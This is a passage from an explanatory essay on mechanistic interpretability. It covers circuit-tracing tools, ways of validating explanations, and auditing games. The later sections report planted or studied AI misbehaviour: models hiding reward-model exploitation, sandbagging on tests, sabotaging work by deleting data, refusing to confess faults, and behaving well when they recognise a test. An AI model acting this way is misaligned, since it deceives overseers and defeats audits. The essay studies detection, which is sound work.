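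Two choices account for most of the improvement. The first was to treat an MLP layer's hidden units as its neurons. Earlier studies had often used the entries of the layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the hidden units. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was to change how gradients are calculated, because they can be misleading where a curved function such as SiLU changes slope. In the earlier worked example, SiLU turned a gate value of 3 into about 2.86, or 0.95 times its input. The new method, RelP, treats that 0.95 as a constant for that prompt. RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas the older method used ten and was less accurate.

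Arora and colleagues report that RelP is also the best attribution method on MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. MIB scores circuits by two measures based on faithfulness. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that benchmarks of this kind test whether a method can locate a circuit, not whether it can explain one. A method could rank first by finding the correct 200 neurons, even if nobody understood what those neurons do.

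Connections remain harder to reduce than neurons. About 200 neurons had been enough for subject–verb agreement, a grammar rule that children learn. When Arora and colleagues instead started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. At ten seconds per connection, a person would need about 280 hours to look at each one once.

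### Handing the work to software

A traced circuit still needs an explanation. ADAG, Arora and colleagues' follow-up, automates both the tracing and the explaining. For each prompt, it traces the neurons and records which words in the prompt drive each one and which possible answers each one promotes. It clusters neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models then describe each cluster and score the descriptions by how well they predict those effects.

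To check the descriptions, the researchers gave ADAG their eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. ADAG's descriptions of what drives each group scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of what each group promotes, ADAG scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. ADAG had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison.

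ADAG then processed a set of questions about state capitals and sorted the neurons into 64 clusters. For the Dallas question, ablating a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Ablating another, labelled "Dallas Texas", cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other clusters had little effect. A person still chose the behaviour, the prompts and the number of clusters.

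These questions had known answers, but ADAG also found something new about a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. It identified 13 neurons, labelled "pills safety redirect", that responded to the word "pills". Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. The label therefore picked out neurons that had been suppressing harmful answers.

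Khan and colleagues built HyVE, a system that uses agents to explain a circuit someone else has located. For each part, it collects observations, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal and tries again if the test refutes it. The researchers ran it on 84 small transformers that follow known programs. One of these computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Haklay and colleagues had identified the risk that an agent would repeat published findings from memory, and using known programs reduced that risk.

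The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role from five options for 79% of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Written descriptions were harder, with a highest average score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system correctly stated what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. These circuits average only two parts each, so the results are weak evidence about circuits with hundreds of parts. Claude correctly explained eight of the ten parts in a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers.

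The stronger models went wrong more often when testing hypotheses than when coming up with good ones, because they made incomplete plans, wrote faulty code or left questions unresolved. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without an error.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing took 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for three small models and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B. Its automated system then took roughly five days to label about 51,000 of the traced internal signals, or one every eight or nine seconds.

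### Training a model to be easier to trace

With all these methods, researchers try to simplify a network that nobody designed to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They argue that methods based on learned features produce readable circuits by hiding computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the method as well as the model.

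They then chose a set of simple tasks and pruned each model down to the parts it needed for each task. The remaining neurons and residual-stream entries often matched natural concepts, with a few easy-to-interpret connections. A reader could follow these connections without error nodes or hand-drawn groups.

Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to read but the models worse at predicting text, though larger models improved the trade-off. In their post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers call such models extremely expensive to train and run, and think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model directly in this way. They mainly hope for a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which people could learn how such systems work in general. They also have early results on using sparse models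 to explain existing ones. Until that works, a readable circuit in a sparse model is only indirect evidence about how Claude or Qwen performs the same task.

### Why attention heads look where they do

Because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, they can show what information a head moved but not why. For example, a model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for Haiku has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explains almost nothing. It leaves out the important step, in which a head searches for the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers had already found this step in much smaller models, so on this example the newer method explained less than earlier work had.

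The gap is worse when nobody knows the answer in advance. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku chose B. Its graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(B)", but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. In separate experiments, the researchers found three features that fire on correct options and influence the choice, but they could only guess how the attention heads use them. They describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases.

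In principle, researchers can break down attention too. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position. The larger their dot product, the more the head attends to that earlier position. Since both vectors come from features in the residual stream, researchers can divide the dot product among pairs of features. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair might be "this word is Aunt" in the query and "the previous word was Aunt" in the key.

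The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, an average of 235 features were active on each token, so a single head comparing two positions involves about 55,000 pairs. Several heads may also share one job, so looking at them separately could mislead. In July 2025, Olah and other Anthropic researchers published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between feature pairs and adds them to attribution graphs. Most tracing tools don't do this yet. ADAG, for example, still holds attention patterns fixed, and its developers list explaining attention as future work.

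### Long reasoning and general mechanisms

An attribution graph covers one output token, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At an hour per graph, a researcher would need five working years to study a chain of 10,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are probably routine, but someone would first have to find the ones that matter. The graphs also grow quickly as the prompt gets longer. With 235 active features per token, a 10-token prompt has about 2.8 million possible pairs of features, and a 10,000-token prompt has about 2.8 trillion. The two-step reasoning about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues traced takes place while the model computes a single token, so it doesn't show that the method can follow an argument the model builds over several pages.

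Tracing many prompts doesn't automatically reveal a general mechanism either, because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but each candidate fired on only some. A person can group these features by hand, but the right grouping for one prompt may be wrong for the next.

The researchers could instead examine the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked well for addition. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only features active on at least ten of them, and found that most of the connections made sense. For example, one feature for "ends in 5" receives input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This general mechanism predicts how the model will handle sums that nobody has traced.

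Outside such a narrow subject, interference weights between unrelated features make it hard to trace how features work together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these weights out by giving more importance to connections between features that are often active at the same time. But this also discards connections through which one feature suppresses another, because those two are rarely active together.

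Some of the discarded connections are important. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Normal graphs contain only active features, so a graph of the model answering a question about Michael Jordan would omit the "can't answer" features. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect beforehand that the model treats known and unknown names differently to make that comparison.

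## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a part is right?

A neuron description or an attribution graph is a hypothesis. It can fit every example its author looked at and still be false. Researchers have five main ways to test one, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What counts as success | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The explanation predicts activations or outputs on new text | The new text may resemble the old |
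| Intervention | Changing the part changes the output as predicted | Other parts may do the same job |
| Random baseline | The explanation scores better than explanations of random parts or random networks | Beating chance doesn't make it correct |
| Planted mechanism | The method recovers a mechanism that researchers already know | Mechanisms that arise in training may be messier |
| Proof | The explanation supports a guarantee for every input in a stated set | The guarantee says nothing about inputs outside the set |

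The ranking is rough. For example, a tool could recover a planted mechanism, which is evidence that its method works, and still misdescribe a particular neuron in Qwen or Claude.

### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known case of a convincing but false label comes from BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. The top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different label for the same neuron.

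Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for high activation or at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions in the space of activations. They both found one in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

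Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each one. We should therefore expect the top examples to share a theme even when the direction means nothing.

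The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its fame suggests, because the "neurons" in this study were the 768 entries of the final vector that BERT computes for a sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. We have less reason to expect a single entry of such a vector to have its own meaning. The warning about top examples still applies to any kind of part.

One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, and drew the top examples for each from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. A pattern that holds across those parts is stronger evidence, but the study didn't examine weaker activations, where labels often fail. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable features stayed easy to recognise across their whole range of activation,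 while accuracy in recognising the others dropped sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest.

Testing on varied text doesn't reveal every error either. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a feature with the absorption fault looks fine when researchers score it alone, because another feature covers the cases it misses.

### Two explanations of four neurons

Interventions can settle questions that prediction leaves open. When researchers swapped Texas for California inside Haiku and it answered "Sacramento", they had strong evidence for the intermediate step. But an intervention can also support two different explanations at once. Consider a tiny network that should answer yes when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is on (1) and the other is off (0). It has four neurons:

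h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄

The answer is yes if the output is above ¼.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Full output | Output with only h₁ and h₂ | Output with only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

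The neurons h₁ and h₂ compare the inputs, with h₁ active if a is larger and h₂ active if b is larger. h₃ and h₄ count how many inputs are on and cancel the count when it reaches two. Either pair gives the right answer in all four cases when the other pair is switched off. So one researcher could report that the network compares its inputs and another that it counts them, each with a circuit that gets every answer right. The reverse test, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, would at least show both researchers that something else does the same job.

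Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that such cases are common in small networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are each either on or off, and enumerated every valid explanation. They did this both by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. A single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's causal structure. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

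### Does the problem persist in language models?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that it does, at least in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Yavuz found pairs of neuron groups that had no neurons in common but could each change an answer. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer but, more encouragingly, less common when it was confident.

The circuit researchers find also depends on the examples they choose. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The circuits carried over from one variant to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, including variants of the task about Mary, John and the drink, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The simplest explanation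 is that the model uses different mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. A circuit found for a task may therefore explain the model's behaviour only on the examples used to find it.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related problem in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, changed little between examples of a task, but they also changed little between tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. A researcher may therefore have to choose between an explanation that holds across examples but could describe almost any task and one that is specific to the task but covers few examples.

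The result also depends on how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues, discussed in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), found that faithfulness scores change a great deal with seemingly insignificant choices in how to ablate. For example, setting Yavuz's neurons for capital cities to zero did damage, but giving them activations from other questions did almost none. *Explanation Multiplicity* also found that the circuits produced by different reasonable choices were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not merely different descriptions of the same thing. The choice of procedure can therefore affect what researchers report about the model.

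### Beating chance

Random baselines help catch methods that find patterns everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, and the neurons did no better. Sparse autoencoders failed a similar check that used transformers with random weights as the baseline. Goodfire also included random directions in its study of Qwen.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a standard statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which careless statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to many randomised copies, then compare the scores. If the real network scores higher than all of 99 copies, a network no different from the copies would have had a 1 in 100 chance of doing that well. If 20 of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the chance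 is 21 in 100, and the explanation has little support.

The result depends on which comparison model the researchers use. They can randomise all the weights, randomise those in one block, or use a copy of the model from partway through training. The fully randomised model is the easiest to beat, since almost any trace of learning is enough. The partly trained copy is harder to beat because it has already learned a good deal about language.

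An explanation can beat chance and still be wrong or too general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating a task's shared components did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. But testing the circuit on other tasks showed that this was not evidence of a circuit specific to the original task, because the components were largely the same MLP layers for every task.

### A microprocessor as a test case

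A more direct check is to apply a method to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, while it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games, which corresponds to ablating single neurons. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be misleading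 to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording then measured what each transistor responds to, much as an automated describer does for neurons. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They show five that responded strongly, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. A description such as "responds to bright pixels" could predict the activity of these transistors well while misstating their role.

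Other methods found real structure without explaining it. One recovered the processor's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another correctly detected that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A student of electrical engineering could explain the chip better than all the analyses combined.

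The comparison is somewhat unfair to interpretability research. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Language model researchers can choose narrow prompts, such as the one about Dallas, and swap one internal value for another. Also, unlike a trained network, a chip has tidy modules that people designed.

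Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, and interpretability researchers increasingly do. Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons with chosen rules, and Khan and colleagues tested agents on transformers that follow known programs. Such tests can reveal failures that don't show up in ordinary scores. For example, most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstructed artificial data fairly well but missed nearly all of its true features. A method's success on these tests is harder to interpret, because people plant only mechanisms they can write down, and a language model may contain mechanisms that have no short description.

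### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

Researchers must find a candidate explanation before they can test it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that one form of this search is NP-complete. The task is to find a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input, or to report that none exists. A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the problem for every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

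If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking a candidate means ruling out a failure on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail on other inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

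A toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how a search can go wrong. A network has two on/off inputs, A and B, and six parts:

- one part that copies B
- two parts that copy A
- two parts that switch on when A and B differ
- one part that is always off

The network's output is on when an odd number of its parts are on. The two parts that copy A cancel out, and so do the two that detect a difference, so the output always equals B. The part that copies B would produce the same output on its own.

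Suppose a network has six parts, one of which is always off, and a researcher searches for a small circuit by removing one part at a time and keeping each removal that doesn't change the output. The researcher can remove the part that is always off. But removing any of the other five changes the output for some inputs, so the search stops with a circuit of five parts, even though one part would be enough. To find a smaller circuit, the researcher would have to remove the right group of two, three or four parts at once. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of parts.

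Conmy and colleagues' ACDC also removes one connection at a time. According to Adolfi and colleagues, algorithms of this kind are well suited to the easier problem of finding a working circuit with at least one part it can't do without. Such a circuit may also contain many useless parts. Hadad and colleagues found that one-at-a-time removal can't get stuck in this way if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network doesn't meet that condition, because the copy of B works alone but not together with a single copy of A.

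These hardness results mean that no efficient method works for every possible network, including networks that nobody would train. Practical problems are often easier than the worst case. Programs that solve logic puzzles, for example, handle many large instances of an NP-complete problem, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some circuit searches into that form. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs cover MLPs, which transformers contain, but not transformers as a whole.

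Some useful questions are easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient method for finding neurons that activate strongly on one set of inputs and weakly on another, which is close to what a catalogue of neurons needs. It is also manageable to check whether neurons in a small group serve as backups for one another. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096, whereas a group of 128 has more than 10³⁸ subsets.

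### Explanations that shorten a proof

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including the ones nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to grade explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all.

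To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the models work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input contains 60, 59 and two much smaller numbers, 60 gets about 77% of the attention and 59 about 23%, so the model outputs 60.

This knowledge reduces the number of cases to check. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain extreme inputs, it must also be right on the mixtures in between. These inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. An even shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes the model receives the most harmful of them.

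| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Calculation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models are the same in every row, but the guarantee drops because the shorter proofs use a simplified account of the model and must allow for the worst case in everything that account leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with zero or an average, whereas a proof in effect replaces them with the most damaging values possible.

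This gives researchers two ways to measure an explanation. A better explanation allows a shorter proof, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found signs of both across 102 kinds of proof. Proofs based on the "larger numbers get more" rule gave stronger guarantees for models whose attention followed that rule more exactly.

However, the models are tiny. Judging by their dimensions, each has about 8,300 weights, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about four million times as many. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP layer, so it has no neurons. It would also be harder to keep the guarantee meaningful for a larger model, because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose each of 40 layers adds an unexplained error of +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, the size of the total is typically about √40, or 6.3, but a proof has to allow for 40 unless someone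 can explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest looking for guarantees about typical cases instead.

Hadad and colleagues instead proved that circuits in small image-recognition networks match the full network over a range of inputs. They required a circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every image within a set distance of the test images. They compared these circuits with circuits from an ordinary search, which checks only samples. Only 19% of the ordinary circuits met the stricter requirement in a network that recognises handwritten digits, compared with 47% in one that classifies photographs of everyday objects and animals, and below 10% in one trained on images from a taxiing aircraft.

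The proved circuits were only slightly larger. For the digits, they had 16 neurons on average, compared with 13. But each digit circuit took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second, and each photograph circuit took about 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues accept that current proof tools can't handle the most advanced models.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Optimists can reply that most of these objections set the standard too high. Engineers need explanations that predict what a model will do and help them change it, which is close to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. Adolfi and colleagues take a similarly practical view of what a circuit is for. If two explanations make the same predictions in every situation that matters, nobody has to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well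 defined, so a model can have several explanations without all of them being equally good.

This reply works as long as the situations that matter resemble the ones researchers have tested. In the network with four neurons, the comparing and counting explanations are both right on all four ordinary inputs, but each fails on one of two new inputs in which a has the unexpected value 2. With a = 2 and b = 0, the full network outputs 1, which means yes. The comparing pair also gives yes, but the counting pair gives 0, which means no. With a = 2 and b = 1, the full network outputs 0, which means no. The counting pair also gives no, but the comparing pair gives ½, which means yes.

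Testing on more ordinary text is an inefficient way to find such failures. If an explanation makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, if the model handled a billion requests a day, the explanation would be wrong for about 300,000 of them. Those errors might be concentrated in requests that someone designed to cause trouble.

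In a November 2026 post about Goodfire's results, testingthewaters argued that the choice of texts determines how difficult interpretability looks, and asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. The harder texts listed in the post include "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely, and the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasise in training. One suggested test is to give the model a record of observations from a randomly generated environment and have it predict the next one, which it couldn't have memorised.

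The post contains no experiments, so it is not evidence that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such texts. Someone could test whether they do by having the same judge model use the existing descriptions to predict which of these texts make each neuron fire.

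## Do today's tools find problems in real models?

Amodei's forecast is about finding faults, not describing every part of a model. Researchers use auditing games to measure how often a tool succeeds. They train a fault into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### The model that liked chocolate

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, the one Amodei mentions in his essay. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fault got into the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

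The fault involves reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. The researchers first trained Haiku on text that included made-up documents describing a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate in them and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. Auditors could therefore notice an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in the wrong recipe, and still miss that Haiku was producing whatever it had learned a flawed reward model would like.

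*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

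The interpretability tools may have contributed less than this suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fake Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have helped partly by giving the agents another way to search the training data. That could still be useful to developers, since they have the data, but it would help less with a fault that no document describes.

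Talking to the model is not an easy alternative. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, prompting alone did not expose the fault in a public copy of the model.

### Fifty-six faulty models

Testing a tool on one fault can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in copies of Llama-3.3-70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each fault and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

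The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
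| A second AI supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Allowing ten guesses also makes all the success rates look better than they would in a real audit, since an agent can succeed even if nine of its guesses are wrong.

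Tools that used a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their fault from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting it. On those models, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

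Interpretability tools did help with some faults. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, an agent using chat alone found the fault in 1 of 16 runs. The agent found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with a behavioural tool that supplies the first words of the model's reply.

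Agents also missed clues in the tools' output. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the fault, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting activations towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

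Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so faults that arise more diffusely could be harder to find.

### Telling faulty models from healthy ones

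In these games, the auditors knew that something was wrong, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know this and must also avoid false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging.

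After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three healthy models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The auditors relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but they also used linear probes trained to detect deception. The probes correctly identified one sandbagger but also gave false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

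In a second round, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier task, working from the models' behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two healthy versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher given two hours to study the results sorted all five models correctly.

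The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it left out that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. These saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch one that was.

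### Reading words from the residual stream

An expert still has to interpret the results of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Several newer methods are designed to describe a model's overall state at one moment in words, rather than list its parts.

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons' output vectors, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026. Researchers compute one lens for each layer, in three steps:

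1. They run the model on a prompt and pick a token position.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The resulting table of numbers is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. They average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts.

In symbols, where h is the residual stream, ℓ is the layer, t is the chosen position and t′ is the same position or a later one:

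J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then convert the result into word scores, as the model does with its final layer. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and that in the final layer the first stood for "dog" and the second for "Texas". If J_ℓ for an earlier layer had the rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3), an activation of (2, 1) in that layer would score 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 for "dog" and 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1 for "Texas", so the lens would read it as "Texas". An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and would wrongly read the same activation as "dog", because its first number is larger.

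The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory in neuroscience. People can't observe most of what their brains do, such as adjusting their posture, but they can describe a small part of it and use that part to plan and reason. According to the theory, this part is held in a shared store that many brain processes can read. The researchers found something similar in language models, where only a few of the lens's words are strongly active at a time. When they suppressed this activity, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that they had to do internally.

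The lens can reveal things that a model's replies do not. During safety tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes led to new harmful behaviour, so a model may behave well on such a test because it recognises it. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

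A word from the lens can still mislead. The lens might return "fake" because the model has recognised a test, or just because the prompt mentions a forged invoice. Because the lens averages over many prompts, it shows what an activation usually leads the model to output, which may differ from its effect in a particular case. It also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

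Some information may affect the model without appearing in the lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, describes a model that uses the fact that a text is in Spanish both for ordinary language processing and for reporting and reasoning. Intervening through the lens disrupted only the reporting and reasoning. An auditor who found no sign of a harmful goal in the lens therefore could not rule out that such a goal was affecting the model automatically.

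### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They write a question with a placeholder token in front of it, such as "? Is this a positive sentiment?", and add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

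h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

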